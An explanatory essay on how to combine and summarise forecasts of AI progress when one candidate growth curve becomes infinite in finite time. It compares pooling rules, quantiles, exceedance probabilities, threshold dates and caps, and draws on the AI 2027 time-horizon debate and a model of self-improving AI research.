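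*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that an infinite horizon requires an AI that can do everything humans can do, reliably enough and within limits on time and computing power. The AI doesn't have to solve every conceivable problem, because the length of a task is the time that humans who succeed at it need, rather than an intrinsic measure of its difficulty. If such a system needs only a finite amount of computing power and algorithmic progress, the horizon must reach infinity at that point, whereas an exponential curve stays finite at every finite point.

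titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, rejects the argument. titotal, a computational physicist, points out that the forecasters had earlier been unwilling to endorse it themselves. They had conceded that the test measures an absolute success rate, so an AI could beat humans at every length and still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling as tasks got longer. titotal also argues that an infinite horizon, taken literally, refers to a task that a human could finish only with infinite time. A person given an unimaginably long but finite time could accomplish a great deal, so titotal finds it unreasonable to expect horizons to shoot to infinity.

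The literal reading is too strict, since an infinite horizon requires only a success rate that stays above 80% at every task length, not an infinitely long task. The earlier concession is a bigger problem for the forecasters. Suppose an AI averages one fatal error per million hours of work, however long the task. Its 80% horizon is finite, at about 223,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time human work. For the horizon to be infinite, the hourly risk of a fatal error must fall fast enough as tasks get longer to keep the expected number of fatal errors below 0.223, however long the task.

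The forecasters address this with a thought experiment about human programmers sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. With a speedup of a million, a success rate of about 1.6 in a million per attempt would give an 80% chance of at least one success. They conclude that an AI with better long-term planning skills than humans is substantially more likely to have an infinite horizon than a finite one, but they don't rule out a finite one.

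This works only if the programmer can tell which attempt succeeded and the failures are independent. The ordinary success rate must also stay above some fixed level greater than zero. If it keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer, any fixed speedup eventually stops being enough, and the horizon is finite again. Nobody has data on tasks long enough to settle this. METR's longest tasks take humans only 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR advises against using its tasks to estimate longer horizons.

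Even if the horizon can become infinite, that doesn't establish how it would get there. The forecasters accept that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before that point, although they think this less likely. The argument therefore supports giving some weight to curves that reach infinity, but it isn't a reason to prefer the one in *AI 2027*, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

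Ord describes an infinite horizon as perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, which is not the same as unlimited intelligence. A system with an infinite horizon could still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work, and other systems could solve harder problems with less computing power.

A forecast of time horizons can therefore keep its probability at infinity. That probability is the chance that, by the forecast date, some AI system succeeds often enough at tasks of every length. A forecaster who puts that chance at 20% should have 20% of the forecast at infinity, whichever curves are in the mixture. A mixture of exponentials alone would put none there. Any forecast with some probability at infinity has an infinite mean horizon. The same forecast expressed as a success rate on tasks of a stated length has a finite mean, because a success rate cannot exceed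 100%.

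## Does the result depend on the rule for averaging?

The running example puts a 5% probability at infinity because its rule is to average the candidates' probabilities. Other rules, applied to the same two candidates, put from 0 to 50% there. The table applies five rules to the forecast for year 10, first with the usual 10% weight on the singular curve and then with 60%.

| Rule | At infinity, weight 10% | At infinity, weight 60% | Median, weight 10% |
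|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 5% | 30% | 1,130 |
| Average the quantiles | 50% | 50% | infinite |
| Average the densities geometrically | 0 | 0 | 99,000 |
| Weighted median of the quantiles | 0 | 50% | 1,024 |
| Average the growth exponents | 0 | 0 | 1,540 (a single curve) |

### Averaging probabilities

The running example averages the candidates' probabilities, a rule known as the linear pool. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 judgment that most applications still focus on this rule.

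Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue for linear pooling from two requirements. The pooled probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the individual forecasts give it, and if all the forecasts are identical, the pool should match them. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools meet both requirements. In the running example, the first requirement means that the pooled chance of infinity can't depend on how the candidates spread their probability over finite values, or on whether the forecaster works with y or its logarithm.

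Dietrich and List doubt the first requirement. They see no reason why the pooled chance of "snow or wind" should depend only on the chance each expert gives it, and not also on the chances they give snow and wind separately. They also object that the result depends on whether the forecasts are pooled before or after learning from new data. Suppose new data are three times as likely under the singular curve as under the exponential. Updating the mixture raises the singular curve's weight from 10% to 25%. Updating each candidate separately and then pooling with the old weights leaves it at 10%.

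Bayesian model averaging removes this conflict. It is a linear pool whose weights are the probabilities that each model is true, so new data change the weights too. In *Bayesian model averaging*, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) argue for it on the grounds that analysts who select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data end up overconfident. A weakness that matters here is that the method assumes one of the models is true, as *Forecast combinations* points out.

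*Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) distinguishes model averaging, which produces model probabilities, from forecast combination, which uses whatever weights make the best forecast. If the 10% in the running example came from forecast combination, it would not be the probability of the singular curve, and the 5% would be hard to interpret as the chance that the singular date comes before year 10.

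### Averaging quantiles

A forecaster can instead average values at a fixed probability. The 25% quantile of the combined forecast is then the weighted average of the candidates' 25% quantiles, and the same holds at every other level. Half of the singular curve's distribution for year 10 is infinite, so all its quantiles above the median are infinite. Averaging them in with a weight of one tenth still gives infinity, so the combined forecast has 50% of its probability at infinity.

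Reducing the weight doesn't help. At a weight of one in a billion, the combined forecast still has half its probability at infinity. Its 49% quantile is about 109,000, compared with about 1,000 for the exponential alone. With the same weight, the linear pool would put a probability of only one in two billion at infinity.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, describes averaging quantiles as equivalent to drawing one outcome from each candidate at the same percentile and averaging the outcomes. A draw at the 70th percentile of the exponential therefore always comes with a draw at the 70th percentile of the singular curve, which is infinite, so the average is infinite too. In the linear pool, each outcome comes from only one candidate, and nine draws in ten don't come from the singular curve.

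This reverses the rule's usual effect. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) combines two normal distributions with different means. Averaging probabilities gives two peaks, while averaging quantiles gives one peak and tails generally thinner than those of either distribution. Lichtendahl and colleagues proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013) that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. When one curve is singular, the means of the two averages still agree, but only because both are infinite, and neither average has a finite variance.

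The result also depends on the scale used for averaging. If the forecaster averages quantiles of log y, the combined 10% quantile falls from about 19,400 to about 780, but every quantile above the median is still infinite. Averaging quantiles of 1/y removes the infinity, because 1/y is zero when y is infinite. Each quantile of the combined forecast is then about 11% higher than the exponential's. For example, if y is the speed of a machine, averaging quantiles of speed gives a 50% chance of infinite speed, while averaging quantiles of the time per job gives no chance of it.

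Quantile averaging has a mixed record on ordinary data. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that it beat averaging probabilities on forecasts of output growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, both when the average probability forecast was overconfident and when it was underconfident. Cooke tested it on 49 studies in which 530 experts had also answered 580 questions with known answers. The quantile average failed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% significance level in 28 studies, while an equally weighted linear pool failed in 2. Cooke argues that this is because the width of the quantile average doesn't reflect how far apart the experts are. Only 26% of the experts passed the test individually, so a rule that ignores their disagreement was unlikely to pass. Cooke's test is more relevant to rival growth curves, which disagree enormously, but neither comparison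 involved forecasts with infinite values.

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the linear pool and the quantile average. On a graph of cumulative probability, the linear pool averages along vertical lines and the quantile average along horizontal ones, while the compromise averages along slanted lines. If these lines fall from left to right, each crosses both candidates' curves at finite values, and the combined curve levels off at 95%. Every angle except exactly horizontal therefore gives 5% at infinity in the running example, and the 50% arises only in that limiting case.

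### Averaging densities geometrically

The logarithmic pool raises each candidate's density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product to total one. The exponential gives infinity zero probability, and zero to the power 0.9 is still zero, so the pool gives infinity zero probability too.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. Any candidate with a positive weight, however small, can rule out an outcome by giving it zero probability. Even if the singular curve had a weight of 99%, the exponential's 1% would remove the infinity.

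But the singular curve also rules out values. Its slowest version reaches about 91,000 in year 10, so it gives zero probability to anything lower, which is where the exponential has nearly all of its probability. The pool can only use values that both candidates allow. Its median is about 99,000, and 95% of its probability is between 91,000 and 128,000. The pool is therefore confident in a range that neither candidate supports. The exponential gives values that high a chance of about 5 in 100 billion, and the singular curve gives that range only 5%.

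That outcome is an artifact of treating the date as the singular curve's only uncertainty. If the curve's finite values had the same factor-of-2 error as the exponential, every finite value would have a positive probability, and the pool's median would be about 1,600. Adding this error changes the median by a factor of 60 here but would hardly affect the linear pool. Dietrich and List avoid such cases by requiring every forecast to give every outcome a positive probability, since otherwise every outcome might get zero probability from at least one expert.

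In the logarithmic pool, tiny probabilities have nearly the same effect as zeros. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) pools probabilities of 0.001 and 0.5 with equal weights and gets about 0.03, where the linear pool would give 0.25. In the running example, suppose the forecaster allowed a 0.1% chance that growth under the first candidate reaches infinity by year 10. If the forecaster pools just the two possibilities, infinite or finite, the linear pool gives infinity a probability of 5.1% and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.2%. Changing the 0.1% to one in a million lowers the linear pool's figure only to 5.0%, but lowers the logarithmic pool's to 4 in a million. The logarithmic pool's result therefore depends mainly on a probability that nobody could estimate.

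The argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether a group's members update on new data before pooling or after. Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (1984) shows that, under certain regularity conditions, it is the only pool with this property when the members agree on how likely the data are under each hypothesis. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) interprets the pool, for experts who start from a common prior and see different evidence, as the opinion of a hypothetical expert whose evidence has the average strength of theirs.

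Averaging the evidence is not obviously right, though. Dietrich and List defend the logarithmic pool for experts who interpret the same information differently. If each expert has separate evidence, they argue, the evidence should accumulate, so several experts who independently arrive at 90% should together be more than 90% sure. In that case they prefer to multiply the probabilities without averaging. *Support for Geometric Pooling* finds that, under certain assumptions, the logarithmic pool matches the full Bayesian answer even when the experts' information is private. Multiplying also keeps the veto, so the choice between multiplying and averaging the evidence doesn't affect the infinity.

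The logarithmic pool is consistent under learning, but it can be inconsistent when events are combined. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that pooling the chance of "A or B" directly can give a different answer from pooling A and B separately and adding, even when A and B are mutually exclusive. The linear pool gives the same answer both ways. The only formula that passes both tests is adopting one expert's opinion. Some statisticians, including Lindley, have replied that a pool is not one person's belief and need not behave like one.

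### Taking the weighted median

At each quantile level, a forecaster can sort the candidates' values and take the one at which the running total of the weights passes one half. With 90% of the weight on the exponential, that is always the exponential's value, so the singular curve has no influence on the combined forecast.

With two candidates, the singular curve has no effect on the weighted median at a weight of 49%, but at 51% the combined forecast is the same as the singular curve's, with half its probability at infinity. The change is less abrupt with more candidates. If the exponential and the singular curve each had 40% of the weight and a double exponential had the other 20%, the high quantiles would be those of the double exponential whenever it lay between the other two. In general, a quantile is infinite only if curves with at least half the total weight are infinite at that level.

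Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the median as the most extreme form of trimming, which discards outlying forecasts before averaging. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that the median of the experts' probabilities is better calibrated than their mean when the experts are independent and each is well calibrated. Calibration means that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. This result is a good reason to ignore a stray expert, but a poor reason to ignore a hypothesis that the forecaster has deliberately given a 10% chance.

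### Averaging exponents, reciprocals or dates

Averaging the parameters and drawing one curve from them also gives a singular curve. The exponential has a growth exponent of 0, and the singular curve's exponent averages 0.158 over its possible dates. The weighted average is 0.0158, and any exponent above zero makes the curve reach infinity in finite time. This curve reaches about 1,540 in year 10 and infinity in about 91 years. If the singular curve had a weight of 1%, the date would be about 910 years away.

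Averaging parameters has some basis for normal distributions, because averaging the quantiles of two normal distributions gives a normal distribution with the average mean and the average standard deviation. This doesn't hold for growth curves with different exponents. Averaging their parameters replaces a 90% belief that growth will never reach infinity with certainty that it will, at a date that neither candidate predicted. It also omits the 5% chance that growth reaches infinity by year 10.

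Averaging reciprocals gives a finite number because the reciprocal of infinity counts as zero. In the running example, the average of 1/y in year 10 is about 1/895. If y is a machine's speed, this correctly gives the average time it will need for a fixed job. But we can learn almost nothing about the singular curve from it, because a machine 91,000 times as fast as today's and an infinitely fast one both finish the job in practically no time.

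Averaging dates also gives a finite result, as long as every candidate reaches the chosen level. The exponential's central path passes a million in year 19.9, and the singular curve does so on average in year 8.4, so the weighted average is year 18.8. This average estimates when y passes a million, but not how large y will be in year 10. The method fails for the date when y becomes infinite, because the exponential never reaches infinity and so there is no finite average date.

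### One unknown curve or several imperfect experts

Much of the work on these rules concerns groups of people. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986), a standard survey, deals mainly with how to combine experts' opinions into a consensus. The running example instead has a single forecaster with two hypotheses, at most one of which is right.

For that problem, the laws of probability determine the rule. If a forecaster gives the singular curve a 10% chance, and thinks that under this curve the singular date has a 50% chance of falling before year 10, then the chance of reaching the singularity before year 10 must be 5%. Any other figure contradicts one of those two judgments. The forecaster can still revise the judgments, for instance by deciding that growth will leave the curve before the singular date, but changing the rule doesn't revise them.

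The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* extends the argument to experts. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%, and the listener would trust whichever is right but can't tell which that is. The experts then act as rival hypotheses, so the post recommends averaging their probabilities, which gives 5.5%. Averaging log odds, as the logarithmic pool does, gives 3.2%.

According to Howerton and colleagues, the linear pool keeps the disagreement between forecasts because it treats them as alternative possible futures, whereas quantile averaging treats them as noisy versions of a single correct distribution and so cancels the disagreement like sampling error.

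They tested this with four simulated models of an epidemic among 1,000 people. Two assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wanes, in which case the disease either dies out after the first wave or becomes permanent. When it became permanent, there were 1,500 to 2,000 cases in a year, while other outbreaks mostly ended with 500 to 1,000. Averaging quantiles produced a forecast that peaked between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where few outcomes fell, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of simulated outcomes. Waning made little difference to the largest number of cases in any week, and the models' forecasts of that number differed mainly because of their transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, quantile averaging scored better on these forecasts 71% of the time.

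An exponential and a singular curve represent different assumptions, as in the immunity example. Howerton and colleagues warn that averaging quantiles in such a case can understate extreme outcomes. With a singular curve, it overstates them instead, giving them a probability of 50% rather than 5%. Both errors come from treating the forecasts as chance deviations from a true curve halfway between them.

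The main criticism of the linear pool is that its forecasts are too spread out. When well-calibrated experts disagree, averaging their probabilities gives an underconfident forecast. This criticism doesn't apply to rival curves, because each curve's forecast is conditional on that curve being right, and nobody expects both to be calibrated. *Forecast combinations* reports a more serious objection, that forecasters almost never have a true model among their candidates, so combining forecasts is closer to pooling information than to finding the right model. That is a reason to add candidates, such as a curve that accelerates and then levels off, or to doubt the 10%. Quantile averaging would still be unsafe, because any positive weight on an infinite quantile makes the average infinite, however the weights are interpreted.

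Real forecasts often mix both kinds of disagreement, and Howerton and colleagues suggest that one rule may suit combining forecasts built on similar assumptions, and another may suit combining groups of such forecasts. Suppose two experts both use the singular curve, but one spreads the singular date evenly over years 5 to 15 and the other over years 8 to 20. The forecaster regards the difference as estimation error. Averaging the quantiles of their dates gives an even spread from 6.5 to 17.5, with a 32% chance that the date falls before year 10. Averaging the quantiles of y at year 10 would instead give a 50% chance, because the average is infinite at every quantile where either expert's value is infinite. The forecaster can then use the linear pool to combine the singular curve with the exponential, which puts 10% of 32%, or 3.2%, of the probability at infinity.

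## Which summaries of the forecast stay finite?

In the running example, averaging the probabilities puts 5% of the year-10 forecast at infinity, so the forecast has no finite mean. Most other summaries of year 10 are still finite. Whether a particular summary is finite depends on how the probability at infinity compares with the quantile, level or date the forecaster reports.

### The finite-quantile rule

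To find the q-quantile of a forecast, raise y until the cumulative probability F(y) reaches q. With a probability of w·p at infinity, F(y) levels off at 1 − w·p. The q-quantile is therefore finite if

q < 1 − w·p

and infinite if q is larger than that. At exactly 1 − w·p it is also infinite, unless the finite outcomes have an upper limit. If there are several singular candidates, w·p becomes the sum of their separate products.

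In the running example, 1 − w·p is 95%.

| Quantile | Value in year 10 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,130 |
| 80% | 2,400 |
| 89.9% | 8,500 |
| 90% | 91,000 |
| 92.5% | 1.1 million |
| 94% | 87 million |
| 94.9% | about 10^14 |
| 95% and above | infinite |

The mixture's quantiles below 90% come from the exponential, shifted slightly by the singular curve. For example, the mixture's 80% quantile is the exponential's 88.9% quantile (0.8/0.9). Quantiles from 90% up come from the singular curve, so the 92.5% quantile is the value on the curve that reaches infinity in year 12.5. The quantiles jump at 90% because the mixture has almost no probability between the two candidates.

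The probability at infinity corresponds to corrupted data in statistics, where the breakdown point of an estimate is the share of the data that has to be corrupted before the estimate can become arbitrarily wrong. *When large n is not enough* (Prendergast and Staudte, 2015), a study of income inequality measures, gives the breakdown point of the q-quantile as the smaller of q and 1 − q. The breakdown point is therefore 50% for the median and 5% for the 95% quantile. It is zero for the mean.

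Quantiles, unlike means, also carry over from one scale to another. The 80% quantile of log y is the logarithm of the 80% quantile of y, so a forecaster who works in logarithms and converts back gets the same quantile.

The median can become infinite if the singular curve is the whole forecast. When Roodman starts the best-fit model of gross world product in 10,000 BCE, half of the possible histories reach infinity by 1527, so the model's median is infinite from then on. If such a model had a 10% weight in a mixture, it could never make any quantile below 90% infinite.

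The quantiles above 90% become infinite one after another as the forecast date moves further into the future. In the running example, the 99% quantile becomes infinite in year 6, the 97.5% quantile in year 7.5 and the 95% quantile in year 10. On a chart with a 5%–95% band, the upper edge would therefore become infinite at year 10, while the median would keep doubling about once a year.

### An upper bound that turns on a tenth of a point

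Forecasters often publish a 5%–95% range. In the running example, its upper end is infinite, but a slightly lower weight on the singular curve would make it finite. The table varies only that weight.

| Weight of the singular curve | 95% quantile in year 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 |
| 4% | 5,100 |
| 6% | 370,000 |
| 8% | 28 million |
| 9% | 2.3 billion |
| 9.9% | about 10^16 |
| 10% | infinite |

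Nobody knows the weight of a growth curve to within even two percentage points. The median rises only from 1,024 to 1,130 over the same range of weights.

Estimating the 95% quantile by simulation adds noise. Out of 10,000 draws from the mixture, about 500 will be infinite, give or take 22. The software returns a finite quantile if fewer than 500 are infinite and an infinite one if more than 500 are, so two runs of the same program can give different answers. A finite answer could easily be anywhere above 600 billion. Prendergast and Staudte warn that even 10,000 observations can leave large errors in quantile estimates from skewed data. For one heavy-tailed distribution, the true ratio of the 90% quantile to the 10% quantile was 40, and their 95% intervals for it were about 6 wide on average.

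Switching to the 90% quantile does not help here, because it lies right at the gap between the candidates. Lowering the diverging curve's weight from 10% to 9.9% cuts that quantile from 91,000 to 8,500. The 80% quantile is safer because it stays between 1,800 and 2,400 for any weight up to 10%.

Averages over the top of the distribution can't replace quantiles, because they can be infinite even when the quantile is finite. Bank regulators use Expected Shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Chen and Wang point out that it can be infinite for losses with an infinite mean, which makes it hard to interpret as an amount of capital to hold. In the running example, the 80% quantile is 2,400, but the average of the top 20% is infinite. Capping the outcomes would make that average finite, but its value would depend on the cap.

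### The chance of exceeding a level

A forecaster can also fix a level and report the chance of exceeding it. For a level Y, this exceedance probability is

P(y > Y) = w·P2(y > Y) + (1 − w)·P1(y > Y)

where P2 is the chance under the singular curve and P1 the chance under the exponential. It is always between 0 and 1, whatever the curves do, and changing w by one percentage point can't change it by more than one percentage point.

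| Level | Chance of exceeding it in year 10 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% |
| 1 million | 7.6% |
| 1 billion | 5.6% |
| 1 trillion | 5.2% |
| Any finite level | at least 5% |

Lowering the weight from 10% to 9.9% reduces the chance of exceeding a million from 7.6% to 7.5%, but it moves the 95% quantile from infinity to 10^16.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, reports its results as the chances of passing set thresholds. It models what happens after AI takes over all of AI research, with computing power held constant. It gives about a 60% chance that better software alone would pack at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance for at least ten years. The model puts a ceiling on software. Without one, software would reach infinity in finite time in every run where the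 returns to research stayed above a critical value, and any average that included those runs would be useless. About 60% of the runs start above that value.

The probability of ten years of progress depends more on the ceiling than the probability of three years does, though. Three years of progress is roughly a thousandfold gain in effective computing power, and even the lowest ceiling in the model allows a millionfold gain. Ten years is a gain of 10^10, which the lower ceilings rule out. The probability of exceeding a level is most trustworthy when that level is well below the point where the curve might stop applying. Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers.

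Medical researchers face the same choice of level. *Analysis of Survival Curves* describes "milestone" analysis, which reports the share of patients alive at a time fixed in advance, such as 60 months. Researchers proposed it because it captures the long-term survivors, but the result depends on the milestone they pick. A growth forecast can easily address this problem by listing several levels in a table. It is better to choose the levels before running the model, so that the results can't influence the choice.

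### Separating out the infinity and the candidates

Another approach is to report the probability of infinity separately and then summarize the finite outcomes. In the running example, y has a 5% chance of being infinite. If y is finite, its median is about 1,070 and it has a 5% chance of exceeding 107,000. Both parts are needed because the second alone would give a 95% quantile of 107,000, while the full forecast's 95% quantile is infinite. The mean is infinite even if y is known to be finite.

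The forecaster can also show each candidate curve beside its weight. The table uses an assumed error of a factor of 2 for the exponential at every date, which is equivalent to an error of about a year either way in when the exponential passes a given level.

| | Exponential | Singular curve | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 90% | 10% | |
| Median in year 10 | 1,024 | infinite | 1,130 |
| 5%–95% range in year 10 | 330 to 3,200 | 130,000 to infinity | 340 to infinity |
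| Probability at infinity in year 10 | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of exceeding 1 million in year 10 | almost 0 | 76% | 7.6% |
| Median date of passing 1 million | year 19.9 | year 8.6 | year 19.8 |
| 5%–95% range of that date | 18.3 to 21.6 | 5.4 to 10.8 | 8.6 to 21.5 |

Readers who disagree with the weights can substitute their own and recompute the probabilities by multiplication. For example, a 2% weight on the singular curve gives a 1% probability at infinity and a 1.5% chance of exceeding a million. The mixture's quantiles are harder to adjust.

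The separate columns also show that neither candidate supports year 14 as the date for passing a million. The mixture has only about 0.2% of its probability between years 11 and 17, but its range in the last row, from year 8.6 to year 21.5, could make year 14 look like a reasonable guess.

### From levels to dates

The last two rows of that table turn the question around. Instead of fixing a date and asking how large y will be, they fix a level and ask when y will pass it. For a quantity that never falls, the two questions draw on the same probabilities, because y exceeds a million in year 10 exactly when its threshold date for a million comes before then. But the values are much easier to handle. On a singular curve that starts at 1, the threshold date for a level Y is

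t = tc·(1 − Y^(−B))

and this is earlier than tc for every finite Y.

| Level | Exponential | Singular curve, tc = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | year 19.9 | year 8.6 |
| 1 billion | year 29.9 | year 9.5 |
| 1 trillion | year 39.9 | year 9.8 |
| 10^18 | year 59.8 | year 9.97 |

The two central paths pass a million about 11 years apart, although their values in year 10 differ by an infinite factor.

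Published AI forecasts often take this form. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents and the economics of software, extends the trend in METR's time horizons to a workday (8 hours), a workweek (40), a workmonth (167) and a workyear (2,000). It gives a 5%–95% range for each date by resampling the AI models in the data 10,000 times. The trend is exponential (a straight line on a logarithmic scale), and the ranges don't include uncertainty about the curve's shape. Dates from a singular candidate could be listed in the same format, because it too would reach a workyear on a definite date.

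In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also forecast a milestone instead of a level. The milestone is AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than stop using it. They now expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

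The median date also depends on how the forecaster computes it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the median of the simulated dates from the date the model gives when every parameter is at its median, and notes that the two can differ significantly. The second method can leave out a singular candidate that has a small weight. In the running example, the median growth exponent is zero, so the curve with median parameters is the plain exponential.

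### Dates that never come

The date when a quantity reaches a given level can also be infinite, because the quantity may never reach it. Suppose the forecaster adds a third candidate, with a 20% weight, in which growth levels off at 100,000. The quantity then has a 20% chance of never passing a million, so the mean date of passing it is infinite. The finite-quantile rule applies again, with the chance of never reaching the level in place of w·p, so date quantiles below 80% are finite. If the chosen level is infinity itself, the exponential never reaches it, and the original mixture has no finite median date.

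Clinical trials have the same difficulty with recovery times. *Design aspects of COVID‐19 treatment trials* shows that the mean time to recovery is infinite if some patients die first, because those patients never recover. The median is also infinite if fewer than half of the patients eventually recover. The paper discusses counting time only up to a limit, such as 28 days, as one solution.

Surveys can record "never" as a separate answer. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this, or ticked "never". At the 90% mark, 28 of them ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom reported those answers separately and left them out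 of the averages. Counting those answers as infinite would have made the mean infinite, but it would have moved the median only from the 50% to the 60% quantile of the dated answers.

Even among the dated answers, the mean is a poor summary. At the 50% mark, the median year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and with about 160 dated answers, a single answer of 5000 would have raised the mean by about 18 years.

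### An infinite average wait for a certain event

Removing every "never" does not always make the mean date finite. Li and colleagues prove this in their October 2026 model of self-improving AI software.

They start from a standard economic equation for research, in which more effort produces more improvements but each improvement makes the next harder to find. If AI does all the research, effort rises in proportion to capability, and the equation becomes the growth equation. Its exponent is

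B = β(r − 1)

where β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and r is the return to research effort divided by β. B is positive when r is above 1.

In the model, the wait before each improvement is exponentially distributed, with a mean proportional to A^(−B) at capability A. Improvements can vary in size, as long as their sizes are independent draws from one distribution. Whatever that distribution is, the singular date is certain to come if B is positive and certain never to come otherwise.

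When B is known, the date has a finite mean because very long waits are exponentially rare. With the illustrative exponent of 0.39 and improvements that each double capability, its 5%–95% range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

Doubt about B changes this. Leave out the randomness for a moment and let g be the current growth rate, so that the wait is 1/(B·g). The wait is longer than t only if B is below 1/(g·t). If B has a positive probability density π(0) at zero, the chance that it falls between zero and this small number is about

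π(0)/(g·t)

Doubling t halves the chance that the wait exceeds t, so the wait has a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean. Li and colleagues show that the random waits don't alter this limit. Each positive value of B gives a finite average wait, but these averages grow so fast as B approaches zero that the average over B is infinite.

To illustrate, they fit a log-normal distribution to a published 90% interval for r, from 0.727 to 2.094. This gives a 74.3% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15.0% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten. For large t, the chance of waiting more than t months is about 8.67/t. They stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not a forecast of AI progress.

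The 8.67 also shows how slowly the mean wait diverges. Each tenfold band of waits from 10 years up (10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, and so on) adds about 20 months to it. A forecaster who ruled out values of B below 0.01 would get a finite mean wait, and lowering that cutoff to 0.001 would add only about 20 months. The earlier tables of the singular curve's tail show that the mean level lacks this stability.

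The fastest-accelerating curves make the mean level infinite, whereas the mean wait is infinite because of curves that hardly accelerate at all. With B at 0.001, for instance, the wait would be about 540 years, and nobody should expect the growth equation to hold that long. An infinite mean wait is therefore no reason to think the event is far away.

The median of 17.3 months should be reported as conditional on r being greater than 1, because it excludes the 25.7% chance that r is 1 or less and the singular date never comes. With those cases included, the same distribution for r gives a median of about 27 months. The 70% quantile is then about 12.6 years, the 74% quantile is about 165 years, and every quantile above 74.3% is infinite.

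### Choosing a summary for a purpose

Someone preparing for an event needs an early quantile of its date, which the long tail of late dates hardly affects. In an example by Li and colleagues, with doubling-sized improvements and known parameters, the singular date has a 95% chance of being at least 2.148 expected doubling times away. To have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Planning around the mean wait of 4.22 doubling times would delay the start until the expected doubling time had fallen to 2.8 months, which would often be too late.

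The median suits someone who wants a single typical value for year 10. It reflects how much probability lies above it but not how far above. If the 10% candidate predicted exactly 10,000 instead of following a singular curve, the mixture's median would still be 1,130. For someone worried about one level, such as the load at which a system fails, the chance of exceeding that level is more useful, though it also doesn't reflect how far above the level y might go. The probability at infinity is narrower still, because it excludes the 2.6% chance that y is finite but above a million.

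Threshold dates leave out what happens after the threshold. An exponential that doubled every 5.2 months and the singular curve with tc = 10 would both pass a million in year 8.6. By year 10, the exponential would have reached about 9 million and the singular curve would be infinite. A second threshold would distinguish them, because the singular curve would pass a billion in year 9.5 and the exponential in year 13.

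## Should the forecast be cut off, and where?

Someone who needs a finite mean for year 10 can get one by setting a cap, the largest value the forecast allows. In the running example, however, the size of that mean depends almost entirely on where the cap is.

### What a cap does to the mean

Suppose the cap is 1 million and every larger outcome, including infinity, counts as 1 million. Three groups of outcomes make up the mean:

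- The exponential almost never reaches the cap. Its mean is 1,302 and its weight is 90%, so it adds about 1,170.
- The singular curve passes a million by year 10 if its singular date falls before year 12.58. The chance of that is 75.8%, or 7.58% after applying the curve's 10% weight. Counting each of these outcomes as 1 million adds 75,800.
- Later singular dates give values between 91,000 and 1 million, with an average of about 319,000. Their probability is 2.42%, so they add 7,700.

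The total is about 84,700. If the cap is 1 billion, an outcome reaches it only when the singular date falls before year 10.64. The outcomes at the cap then add 56.4 million to the mean and all the others add 1.4 million, for a mean of about 58 million.

The table also shows a second way to cut the forecast, which is to discard outcomes above the cap and scale up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one.

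| Cap | Mean, excess counted at the cap | Mean, excess discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,170 | 1,300 |
| 1 million | 84,700 | 9,600 |
| 1 billion | 58 million | 1.5 million |
| 1 trillion | 52 billion | 410 million |
| 10^15 | 51 trillion | 130 billion |

For high caps, the mean in the middle column is close to w·p, or 5%, of the cap. It therefore reflects little beyond the probability at infinity and the cap. The median in that column is 1,130 for every cap.

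Averaging logarithms reduces the cap's effect on the combined forecast but doesn't remove it. Raising the cap from a million to a billion still increases the geometric mean from about 1,970 to about 3,050.

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe both methods and propose a third, a smooth transformation. For an upper bound H and a lower bound L, they convert between a bounded quantity Y and an unbounded one Z with

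Y = H − (H − L)·e^((L − Z)/H)

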